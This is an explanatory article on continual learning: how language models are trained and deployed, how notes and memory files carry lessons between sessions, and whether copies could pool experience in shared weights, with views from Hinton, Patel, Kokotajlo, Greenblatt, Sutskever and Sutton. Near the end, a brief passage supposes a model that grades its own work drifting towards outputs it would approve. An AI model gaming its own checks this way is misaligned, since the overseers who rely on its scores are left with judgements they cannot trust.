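# Continual learning and whether deployed copies of an AI model can pool their experience in shared weights

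## How a language model learns, and what its deployed copies keep

Continual learning means improving through successive experience while keeping existing abilities. People do this all the time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not, or at least not the way a new employee does. A company trains a model, releases it, and then runs many copies at once for different customers. Every copy uses the same set of numbers, which stay fixed while the copies run.

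If every copy of a model runs on the same set of numbers, changing those numbers changes every copy, so a lesson from one workplace could in principle reach all the others. Human workers can't share lessons this way. Researchers disagree about how far such sharing can work in practice, and much of the disagreement is about how these models learn.

### Weights and training

A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. To write a reply, the software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

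The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a magazine piece on continual learning, explains, and training adjusts them gradually. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, a program feeds the model a stretch of existing text and checks how much probability it gave to the token that really came next. The less it gave, the larger the error, or loss. Calculus then yields, for every weight at once, the direction in which a tiny change would reduce the loss, and the program moves each weight a little that way. With θ for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

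θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Pre-training repeats this over tens of trillions of tokens. The model uses many of the same numbers for unrelated knowledge, such as bookkeeping and French grammar, so training it on something new can damage what it learned before. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

Developers then refine the model on narrower material, a stage known as post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, attributes a growing share of recent progress to this stage. The simplest form of post-training is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller body of data, often with the same small corrections as before.

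Training an adapter is a lighter way to fine-tune a model. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps each of the model's original tables of weights, W, fixed. It trains two much smaller tables, A and B, and adds their product to the original: W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant. Thinking Machines points out that because W never changes, one server can hold many adapters for the same model and run them at the same time.

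Reinforcement learning trains a model without worked answers. The model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Thinking Machines estimates that an attempt provides a roughly constant amount of information however long it is, while a worked example provides some for every token. For attempts thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning therefore provides about a thousand times less information per token than worked examples do.

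Self-distillation trains a model to do without extra context what it already does when given that context. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as teacher and student. The teacher receives a request x and an expert's demonstration c, while the student receives only x. The student writes an answer y, and training moves its probabilities, π(y | x), towards those the teacher assigns to the same answer, π(y | x, c). How much the student can gain initially depends on how far the demonstration shifts the model's behaviour. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) expresses this as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the teacher starts with no advantage over the student and 1 means the context alone already produces the behaviour the trainer wants.

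### One release, many identical copies

When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a checkpoint, tests it, and loads it onto as many machines as demand requires. A copy, or instance, is one running session of that checkpoint. *Model IDs and versioning*, part of Anthropic's Claude documentation, says that each model name refers to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic does not update the weights behind an existing name, and it releases updated versions under new names. An older Anthropic page describes models with the same snapshot date as "identical across all platforms".

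Copies with identical weights can give different answers, mostly because they are given different text. Chance also plays a part, because the software picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. Anthropic also warns that the systems around the model, such as request-routing software and safety classifiers, can change and cause minor differences in behaviour.

Shenfeld and colleagues describe today's AI systems as static after deployment, and *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that developers revise deployed models in successive versions. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which proposes a way for AI agents to learn without retraining, says most agents run on frozen models because continual updates are expensive and complex. Freezing the weights also protects the model. According to Transformer, if every piece of user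 feedback altered the weights, bad actors could easily corrupt the model, and even well-meaning users would probably make it lose some of its original training eventually.

### A day at a firm

Suppose a wholesaler has a copy spend a day assigning an account code to each line of its supplier invoices. In the morning, the copy repeatedly codes freight charges as general transport costs. The bookkeeper corrects it, explaining that this firm books freight for stock with the cost of the goods. The copy codes freight correctly for the rest of the day, and at five o'clock the bookkeeper closes the session.

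The bookkeeper's correction changed the model's context, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when it produces a response, and likens to working memory. Once the correction is part of that text, the same weights give different probabilities for the next freight line. This is in-context learning. Nobody ran a training step, so the weights at five o'clock were identical to those at nine that morning.

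The context is limited even within a single day. Anthropic's largest context windows hold a million tokens, and the company cautions that accuracy and recall decline as the text grows. When a session nears the limit, software can condense the earlier part into a summary. By mid-afternoon, a correction made at half past nine might be only a line in that summary, or might be missing from it.

When a session closes, its context stops having any effect, and the next copy starts with an empty context. A transcript may well remain on a server, but it doesn't affect a later session unless a program loads it into that session's context.

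That leaves stored notes, if anyone made them. Anthropic explains that each session of Claude Code, its programming assistant, begins with a fresh context. Two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that people write, and notes that the model writes for itself from users' corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both into the context when the next session starts. OpenAI's *Memories* describes how Codex, the company's programming assistant, similarly carries preferences, conventions and known pitfalls into later work. ChatGPT also keeps "saved memories", either because the user asked or because the system picked out a detail as useful.

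So at the wholesaler the answer depends on whether a file now contains a line such as "freight on stock purchases goes with cost of goods". If it does, tomorrow's copy will read the line and probably follow it, though Anthropic says that the model treats such files as context and that nothing enforces them. It advises keeping an instruction file under 200 lines, because longer ones take up context and the model follows them less reliably. If two notes conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. The copy's successor also loses anything the copy worked out during the day that nobody put into words, such as the fact that one supplier always lists freight on the second page.

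Some researchers have built systems that automate the note-writing. The system in The Memory Company's *Learning on the Job* (2026) turns each piece of work into short written rules, using verdicts on the outcome and later corrections, and retrieves the relevant rules when a similar request comes in. *Memento-Skills* keeps a library of skills instead. The agent looks up a skill, applies it through the frozen model, and revises the library based on the result.

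### Learning in notes and learning in weights

The word "learning" covers all of this in ordinary speech, which causes a good deal of confusion. A compact notation helps. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark that tests whether agents get better over a sequence of professional assignments, write a learning update as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

or, without the counters, (θ, s) → U(θ, s, e). Here θ is the weights. The letter s stands for what the system keeps outside the weights, such as memories and skills: the stored notes. Experience, e, consists of records of what happened plus any feedback or scores that came with them. U is whatever procedure turns the old weights and notes into the new ones, and n counts the updates. One update can draw on many interactions, so U need not run after every message.

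If the wholesaler's copy made a note, the update was (θ, s) → (θ, s′), where the notes changed but the weights did not. Any frozen model updates this way, and so does nearly everything that commercial products now call memory. If nobody made a note, the day's update was (θ, s) → (θ, s), and the system kept nothing from the afternoon's good performance. Hou and colleagues similarly distinguish changes that persist from extra computation while answering, which can improve one answer but usually leaves the system as it was.

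Learning in weights changes θ and leaves s the same, so (θ, s) becomes (θ′, s). Fine-tuning the model on the corrected invoices would do this, and so would reinforcement learning on a score for correct coding. Self-distillation can turn a note into a change in weights. With the freight note as the teacher's extra context, training could build the habit into θ, and the firm might then delete the note. Training an adapter is also learning in weights, though the main weights don't change and the developer can attach the adapter for a single customer. A change in weights is therefore not necessarily shared by every copy. Copies can also share notes, as when colleagues keep their instruction file in a common repository for every copy that works on the project.

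The notation covers both online weight updates, which change θ from recent use while the model remains in service, and collecting experience, training on it later and releasing a new version. It also covers a U that teaches the model freight coding but ruins its arithmetic. *Continual Learning Exam* therefore adds to its definition that an update should aim to improve later work and preserve useful earlier abilities.

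### From one copy's experience to everyone's weights

At any moment, all deployed copies of a given model version run on the same weights θ, but each copy produces its own stream of experience, with e¹ coming from the wholesaler, e² from a hospital, and so on up to eᴺ. Pooling means producing a single new θ′ that draws on many of these streams, then running every copy on it. This requires five steps.

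1. Record it. Someone has to keep the invoices, the codes the copy proposed and the bookkeeper's remark, in a form that a training program can use. The firm also has to allow this, and its invoices show what it pays its suppliers.

2. Judge what went well. *Learning on the Job* counts outcome verdicts and later corrections among the feedback that ordinary operation already produces. The freight remark is an easy case. Most of the day's entries drew no comment, either because they were right or because nobody checked. There is also the matter of scope, since the remark was about this firm's books and not about accounting in general.

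3. Change the weights. Any of the training methods above could serve: fine-tuning on the corrected entries, reinforcement learning on a score, or self-distillation from the note, with or without an adapter. The training has to alter how the model codes freight and leave the rest of its abilities in working order.

4. Combine the changes from many copies. A developer can gather the records first and train once on all of them. Or it can train separately on each stream and then merge the resulting weights, a technique that Hou and colleagues list among the ways of updating a model without further gradient training. Either way, the wholesaler's lesson will meet that of some other firm which books all freight as transport.

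5. Test and release. A checkpoint in use gathers paperwork. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which looks for ways to update a model without altering its released file, lists a benchmark report, a safety review by people trying to make the model misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside body's approval. Every item refers to one exact set of numbers. New weights need new tests, and only then can the developer put them under all the copies.

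A developer can try to go through these steps in hours with an online weight update, but normally does so over months, as part of building its next model. So the copy that opens the wholesaler's invoices the next morning has the same weights as the day before, plus whatever is in the notes.

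## The case that copies can pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known argument that copies can share what they learn. The argument starts from a difference between digital and analog hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the abstract of a lecture, Hinton concedes that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but exactly the same model can run on different machines, so its knowledge survives the loss of any one of them. A low-power analog computer, like a brain, would learn by exploiting the quirks of its own parts, so its settings would be of little use on a machine with different quirks. The new machine would have to learn by imitating the old one's outputs, and Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

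Digital copies of a model don't have to learn by imitating one another. Thousands of them can each learn from a different dataset and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from all the data. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. According to Bulk Bookstore's page for *Smarter Than Us*, his book on AI, he had long expected machines to overtake people eventually, but he started warning about them because of their possible advantage in sharing knowledge.

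Hinton quantified that advantage in a June 2026 podcast interview, which Alex Kantrowitz wrote up as *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (2026). He says that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes, according to CEOInterviews' transcript of the passage, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. The blog Jason vs the Noise (2026) gives his figure for human teaching as roughly 100 bits per sentence. On those numbers, one round of averaging moves as much information as ten billion sentences, which would take a teacher about 1,600 years to say at one every five seconds without a break.

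These figures measure how much the channel can carry, and the lesson being sent may be far smaller. The wholesaler's copy learned one freight rule from the bookkeeper. Training on the correction might change a very large number of weights, and a developer would have to send all those changes to the other machines, but the rule itself fits in about one sentence. Language also conveys more between copies than Hinton's figure suggests. A copy that reads another copy's note already knows everything the writer knew, apart from the day's events, so a few words can convey a lot.

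Even so, his comparison shows a real weakness of stored notes. An instruction file of 200 lines, Anthropic's advised limit, holds about 20,000 bits if each line is a sentence and Hinton's rate is right. That is plenty for a firm's accounting rules, but a change in weights would have the advantage for a skill that consists of thousands of small adjustments nobody has put into words.

### One model learning every job

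In Hinton's version the copies study datasets. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, extended the idea to jobs in a June essay. He spent much of the essay arguing that models cannot yet learn on the job the way people do, and he gave even odds that they would be able to by 2032, for any white-collar job. His claim about pooling depends on models first gaining this ability. Copies will then be learning different jobs across the economy, he wrote, and unlike people they will be able to "amalgamate their learnings". In effect, one AI would be learning every job in the world. Patel thought that it "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", without any further progress in algorithms.

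A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Patel's word "functionally" separates his scenario from the more familiar one, in which AI systems design ever smarter successors. In his, the methods could stay the same, and the model would improve by doing work for customers. A person has time to master one or two professions, but a model that had absorbed lessons from accountants' offices, hospitals and machine shops would know more trades than anyone alive, even if it learned each of them no better than a capable person does.

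That argument is for breadth, which alone would leave the best human specialists ahead in their own fields. Pooling could also add depth. A thousand copies doing the same job for a year accumulate a thousand years of experience in it, and if a developer can put all of that into one set of weights, the model will have learned from far more cases than any person sees in a career.

How much the extra experience is worth is less clear. In a later passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel himself expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, he suggests, and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed. He guesses that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of deployed copies, N. One way to write that is

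remaining errors = c · N⁻ᵃ

where c and a are constants. If a were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times as many copies would remove about a fifth of the remaining errors. The next fifth would take ten times as many again.

One reader replied that many jobs have a long tail of unusual cases, and that an AI often has to handle them to replace a worker rather than assist one. Both points can be true, because under a power law the improvement never quite stops, so rare cases remain worth collecting, but each further gain needs many more copies. These diminishing returns also apply mainly within a job, since the first copy to work in a trade that no other copy has tried still has nearly everything to learn.

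### The argument as premises

Put together, Hinton's and Patel's arguments come to this:

1. All copies of a model version have identical weights.
2. Each copy can learn from the work it does.
3. A developer can combine the copies' lessons in one set of weights.
4. The combined model keeps the abilities it had before.

If all four hold, every copy can acquire any skill that one copy has learned and start the next day's work with it.

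Ordinary training already satisfies all four premises. To train a large model, a developer loads the same weights onto many groups of machines and gives each group different text. Each group uses its text to work out corrections to the weights. The groups then average their corrections and all make the same change before the next step. The first premise holds by design, because the weights are identical at the start of every step. The second holds because the text itself contains the answers. Averaging the corrections satisfies the third. The fourth holds because each step draws on a mixture of subjects, so the model keeps practising French and arithmetic while it learns about freight. The result is one model that has learned from trillions of tokens, although each group of machines processed only a small share of them.

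Reinforcement learning is closer to learning on the job, because the copies learn from their own actions. Many copies attempt tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and the training software uses their scores to make one shared change to the weights. However, developers choose the tasks and favour ones that a program can score.

Pooling itself is therefore routine. It is still unclear whether deployed work can replace training data, and the premises are harder to satisfy when it does. Nobody commented on most of the wholesaler's entries, so it is often unclear what a copy should learn from them. If two firms' freight rules conflict, averaging them could produce a rule that is wrong for both. A week of invoices also contains no French, so a model trained only on those invoices could get worse at French. A developer can deal with this last problem by mixing older examples into the new training,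 which researchers call replay, as long as the mixture covers the abilities at risk.

The first premise, which looks like the safest of the four, depends on where the learning takes place. The copies remain identical if their weights stay fixed during the day and the developer trains centrally on the records at night. Learning most resembles a human employee's when each copy updates its own weights while it works, but this also makes pooling hardest, because by evening the developer has thousands of slightly different models to merge.

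### Weekly, then daily, fine-tuning

In a reply to Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario AI 2027, described a way to avoid this difficulty. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, reproduces the reply. In the scenario, developers fine-tune their model again every week, and eventually every day, using a growing share of data from real work. Kokotajlo calls the early-2027 version "janky", and in the scenario better methods replace it by the middle of that year.

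Periodic retraining is the most concrete form of the case for pooling, because it doesn't require inventing a model that updates its own weights while deployed. The developer only has to shorten a retraining cycle that now takes months. All copies run on the same fixed weights between rounds, and the developer trains once per round on the records from every copy, so there are no separate sets of weights to merge.

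The schedule makes the fourth premise harder to defend. Suppose each round of fine-tuning destroyed a tenth of one percent of the model's earlier abilities and nothing restored them. After a year, the model would still have about 95% of them if the rounds were weekly, but about 69% if they were daily. A loss that small in each round is also hard to detect, and the developer would have less than a day to test for it. Daily pooling would need either training that does very little damage or replay good enough to repair the damage as it occurs.

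Kokotajlo gave even odds that flexible learning on the job would arrive by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He had no particular method in mind. He expects AI systems to surpass the best human programmers and then speed up AI research, so that an advance that seems due in 2032 arrives within months. Patel expects learning on the job to set off the rapid gains in ability, whereas Kokotajlo expects it to result from automated research.

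Patel's more recent piece, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), comes closer to Kokotajlo's picture. Patel imagines a base model updated every day from the millions of sessions it has worked through. He acknowledges that pooling many "weight forks", or separately updated versions, into the main model is different from updating one user's weights and may be harder. In due time, he writes, "that too will be solved". He doesn't say how, so his piece makes a forecast about the third premise without adding evidence for it.

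Patel is more persuasive on why companies would try to pool experience. If a model improves through use, the company with the most users gets the most experience to train on, and its lead grows. Companies would also lose experience by holding a model back. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June, and Patel points out that under continual learning, that delay would mean four months of lost experience. He expects companies to offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their sessions, and perhaps to refuse their best models to those who won't. That would help with the first practical obstacle to pooling, getting permission to use the records.

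The cost of running a model also favours shared weights. A chip works efficiently when one set of weights serves many requests at once. For a model such as DeepSeek V3, Patel's rough estimate is that a server should produce more than 2,400 pieces of text at the same time. A person with a private set of weights, making one request at a time, might use over a hundred times more computing power for the same work. Patel concludes that large organisations will be able to afford their own versions and individuals mostly will not. For everyone else, a shared model that has learned from many users would be the cheap way to benefit from experience. Adapters weaken this argument because many customers' adapters can share one server, and Patel limits his estimate to lessons that need a full update.

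Patel also expects AI systems to become more diverse, since different copies will have different experiences. This partly conflicts with his prediction of a single AI that learns about every job. The copies will diverge if they stay separate, but if a developer merges them into one model every night, they all start the next day with the same experience, and most of the diversity is lost. A company could share general skills and keep customers' own habits in adapters, but the more it keeps separate, the less the single AI learns about every job.

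### The cost of learning quickly

Even if all four premises are true, the result could take a long time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point in his reply to Patel's 2025 essay. He found it reasonable to think that a model capable of online learning could quickly become a superintelligence. But he wrote that this might not happen so quickly if sample-efficient learning (learning a lot from few examples) turns out to need a great deal of computing power.

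Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, in a lifetime. He expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon, which equals about 3,300 human lifetimes. He reasons that if a model could learn as much from each experience as the best human learners, with the same amount of computation, existing hardware would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman systems. He infers that models must either learn less from each experience or use more computation to learn from it.

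Suppose it is the second, and a model needs a thousand times the brain's computation to match a person's learning. The same training run then covers a little over three lifetimes of experience. A company could still teach its model a few professions well, but learning every job in the economy would take hundreds of such runs or methods that need much less computation. Patel's conclusion would still hold, except for his claim that this would happen "quite rapidly".

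Pooling helps justify the expense of teaching a model, because the developer pays for a lesson once and every copy benefits. People have to be trained one at a time. Mowshowitz gives the example of American doctors, each of whom needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency. Greenblatt calls the pooled approach "learn once deploy many", and he expects developers to combine it with other tricks to reach very high performance despite poor sample efficiency. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it can learn on the job as well as the best humans.

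A model might therefore not need to learn as quickly as a person does. If it needs a thousand corrections where a bookkeeper would need one, a thousand copies can collect them in a day. Pooling works for mistakes that turn up in many workplaces, such as misreading a common type of invoice. It does little for the wholesaler's freight rule, which only one firm uses, because the other 999 copies have no examples of it.

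## The case that models cannot yet learn on the job

A good deal of any job consists of rules and habits like the wholesaler's freight rule, which is useless to most other firms but which a clerk there must learn to be of much use. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel was optimistic that one AI would eventually learn every job. But in the rest of his discussion of continual learning, he explained why he thought models couldn't yet learn even one job properly.

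He started from his own experience with the models, having spent probably more than a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his podcast. The models rewrote automatic transcripts for readability, picked out clips to post, and drafted essays with him passage by passage. These short, text-in, text-out tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was bothered that the score stayed at five. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking hard about what the audience liked. With a model he could only keep rewording the instructions, which produced nothing close to the same improvement.

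Patel concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise. He thought models' inability to do this also explained why large companies had not reorganised their work around AI, which others blamed on stodgy management. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped that June, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him on the podcast that even if progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on each kind of office work to automate it within five years. Patel replied that more data would let models do more of a job's separate tasks, but they would still fail as employees.

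### What a session leaves behind

Patel agrees that models learn within a session. When he drafted an essay with one, its early suggestions were bad, so he rewrote whole paragraphs himself and showed it the results. About four paragraphs in, its suggestions became good. What it had learned about his style was lost when the session ended.

Patel expected automatic summaries of long sessions to work badly outside programming, because less of the important context there already exists as text. Even in programming, Claude Code sometimes undid an optimisation he had worked hard to find with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

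Patel's best-known illustration is about learning the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines instead that a student gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without practice. When he fails, the teacher improves the instructions for the third. Patel says no child would learn to play this way, and that this is the only kind of teaching a user can give a language model. He told the story again in August 2026, for the Dwarkesh Podcast, this time with an endless queue of students who write the notes themselves. He again concluded that at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

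The saxophone example is convincing for students who each start as beginners, but a fresh copy of a model isn't a beginner. Patel's drafting session also suggests that summaries are a poor test of what notes can do. The model picked up his style from the paragraphs he rewrote. If software had saved that text and loaded it into the next session, the new copy could have started roughly where the old one stopped. The summary would have lost what the model had learned, because it would have replaced the examples with a description of them.

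Saving the examples works only while they fit in the model's context. Four paragraphs fit easily, but six months of an editor's drafts, cuts and corrections could overflow even a million-token context. So Patel's argument is strongest for skills that take thousands of examples to convey and that nobody can sum up in words.

### Training each skill in advance

A developer could instead train the model on each skill before release. For reinforcement learning, this means building an environment, which is a set of practice tasks and a way to score attempts. Patel replied in June that his editors had never needed a purpose-built environment for each part of their work. He could imagine a smarter model that took a general comment from him, invented its own practice problems and trained on them, but he thought this sounded very hard and didn't know how widely it would work.

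Patel (2025) gives a sharper version of this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the training would have to suit the way that particular laboratory prepares its slides, and someone would then have to build another training programme for each new small task. In his view, people are valuable because they don't need a custom-built training programme for each task.

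This argument gets weaker as training programmes take less work to build. If a model could write the training code itself, the biologist would only have to label some slides. She would still have to label enough to train the model, though, while a new human assistant might need only a handful.

Patel also pointed to developers' heavy spending on environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AI that can do everything a person can is not close. But the training would be pointless only if models were going to learn on the job almost immediately. A developer that expected this in three years would still want to sell a model that could use Excel this year, and Patel himself grants that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training.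 The spending is decent evidence that developers didn't expect a solution within months, but it is weak evidence about whether they expected one by 2030.

### How Patel's forecast changed

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor could, after six months, understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing language models. Still, seven years is a long time in this field. Seven years before his forecast, OpenAI had only just released the first GPT model.

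He held roughly the same view that December. He wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, which would put it between late 2030 and late 2035. He expected it to arrive gradually, as in-context learning had. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn from examples in its context, and developers have been improving on that since. He thought that some company would probably release a feature called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be a real but partial advance.

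In December, Patel also rejected some people's expectation that developers would train AI systems that were superhuman at AI research and then let a million copies of them work out how to learn from experience. He found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on without success for most of a century. One reader replied, much as Kokotajlo had to the earlier essay, that these systems would only need to speed up ordinary research.

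Patel has since adopted a view much like the reader's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. He now believes that AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and then make a great deal of progress in a single year.

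In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), recorded later that month, he still says that current models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but it "can't be my video editor". He expects automated research to fix this because researchers can measure progress in AI, including in learning. He suggests, for example, measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen.

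That measure may be easier to improve than the ability Patel wants. A game gives the player constant feedback, whereas a client with half-formed preferences may say nothing for a week and then dislike the result. A model could learn new games very quickly and still be slow to learn what Patel wants from an edit. His new date therefore depends on learning ability carrying over from tasks with a clear score to jobs without one.

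### People as better learners

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called host Dwarkesh Patel's emphasis on continual learning "an important and correct thing". Sutskever thinks the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) has misled people into imagining a finished system that can already do every job. By that standard, he argues, humans aren't AGIs either, because they have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning to make up the difference.

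Sutskever therefore imagines releasing something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, a brilliant and eager student who knows very little. Copies would become programmers or doctors, with a period of trial and error during deployment. The ability to learn would be most of what this product offers, whereas Patel sees the inability to learn at work as a gap in an otherwise impressive product.

Sutskever argues that evolution might explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, since our ancestors practised both for hundreds of millions of years. It can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, because neither existed until recently. He infers that people may simply have "better machine learning, period". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel, because she can tell from the start how badly she is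 doing. Sutskever calls this sense a value function, the reinforcement learning term for an estimate of how well things are likely to turn out.

He takes human learning as proof that a machine could do the same, and says he has ideas about how, but he declined to discuss them in detail. His argument that better learning is possible is a good one, but listeners can't judge from it how near that is. He also said that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which is a possible obstacle. If they do, Greenblatt's estimate of the brain's computation is too low, and matching a person's learning would take more hardware than his comparison suggests.

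### A world too large to learn in advance

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel or Sutskever. He finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because until recently nobody would have used the word "learning" for something that stopped. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning for as long as they are in use. They made their case in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview. When the interviewer suggested that chatbots already learn by storing memories about her, Sutton replied that their weights never change.

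Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. A developer can't supply the best one in advance, so the agent has to keep adjusting after deployment.

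For the same reason, Sutton calls it "a big mistake" to rely on synthetic data, which is training data that software generates. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To generate useful practice data for it, a developer would first need experts who already understood the problem, while the drone could learn from its own flights. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that their engineers keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it, so the engineers are learning from experience on the car's behalf.

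Sutton also doubts that a system that no longer learns could have PhD-level expertise. GPT-6's success with Millennium Prize problems is strong evidence against this, at least in mathematics. But a model can study most of a mathematician's tools in books before release, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who reads it. The wholesaler's way of booking freight was never in any book, so a model can learn it only by doing the job and being corrected. The big world hypothesis is more persuasive about this kind of knowledge.

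The interviewer then asked whether the gap was in the algorithms or only in infrastructure and privacy rules, since a developer could update weights from user interactions today. Javed said it was "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Updating a whole model on a single example damages what the model already knew. The programming company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and making one update from the whole batch. Javed accepted that this is continual learning, but found it very inefficient for a person who wants to teach a model something specific, because that person must compete with what 100,000 others want.

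Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. The basic training rule moves all the weights with the same step size, η. Sutton would give each weight θᵢ its own step size:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − ηᵢ ∂L/∂θᵢ

The training process would learn the values of ηᵢ along with the weights. Most would be tiny, so a new example would substantially change only the few weights that needed to move. Sutton would also continually add new random units to the network and keep the useful ones, which his group has shown can preserve a network's ability to learn. Javed says developers couldn't add all this to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn while it learned everything else. He and Sutton hope to have the method working in the next couple of years. Nobody has yet shown it working in a model as large as today's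 best, so calling the problem "curable" is still a forecast.

Patel pictures one AI that learns every job. Sutton instead expects developers to copy a trained agent and let each copy keep learning from there. Javed expects the copies to become different minds, because there are endless things to learn and no single system could learn them all. But Patel's scenario only requires a system to learn the jobs people do. Each of those jobs fits in one human brain along with a great deal else, so one very large model might hold most of them and still cover only a tiny part of what there is to learn.

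### Choosing what to learn

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, wrote a textbook on continual learning. He told the publication Transformer that a system that learns as people do would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the new information without overwriting old memories. He was responding to Nested Learning, a Google design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Liu thought the design was probably just making the model forget a little less. He said existing methods still depend on people feeding neatly packaged data to the model.

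The wholesaler's copy would have to pick out the bookkeeper's remark and determine how widely it applied before overwriting became a problem. Even if Sutton solved forgetting, a model could still misjudge such a remark and retain the wrong lesson.

Developers haven't solved this problem yet either. In September 2026 Patel discussed it with three AI researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One of them, Charlie O'Neill, leads model training at Baseten, which provides a platform for training models. According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese-language account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that a model starts to lose general abilities after several hundred small updates for a single company or task. This happens both with fine-tuning and with a kind of distillation in which the model trains on its own answers under a teacher's guidance.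 Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it also adds little new knowledge.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's June essay, including the importance of learning on the job, but disagreed that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from how people learn. His best guess is that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, sometimes from a colleague's comments and sometimes from the result itself, and that their brains then make something like a reinforcement learning update. A developer could train a model on the same two kinds of feedback.

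He thinks this works worse for models because they can't check their own work reliably and they need too many examples to learn. A model has to judge its work correctly even while training pushes it towards whatever earns a good judgement. If the wholesaler's copy graded its own invoice coding and trained on the grades, it might get better at the task, or it might drift towards entries it was likely to approve. Self-checking serves much the same purpose as Sutskever's value function. Poor sample efficiency, the second problem, matters most when outside feedback is rare.

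Greenblatt calls both differences of degree and says models are improving at both. When another commenter asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient, he acknowledged that there wasn't great public evidence of recent gains, but inferred them from AI companies' strong incentive to find them.

A difference of degree can still stop a model from learning a particular job. Suppose Patel makes four corrections a day to an editor's work, or about 500 in six months. A training method that needs 5,000 corrections would take five years to learn his taste, and one that needs 50,000 would take fifty. Greenblatt thinks Patel's own podcast tasks are easier than this, and that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle them. He says nobody had yet turned that into an easy-to-use product, and he thinks companies hadn't bothered with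 more ambitious learning in deployment because they could get larger gains elsewhere.

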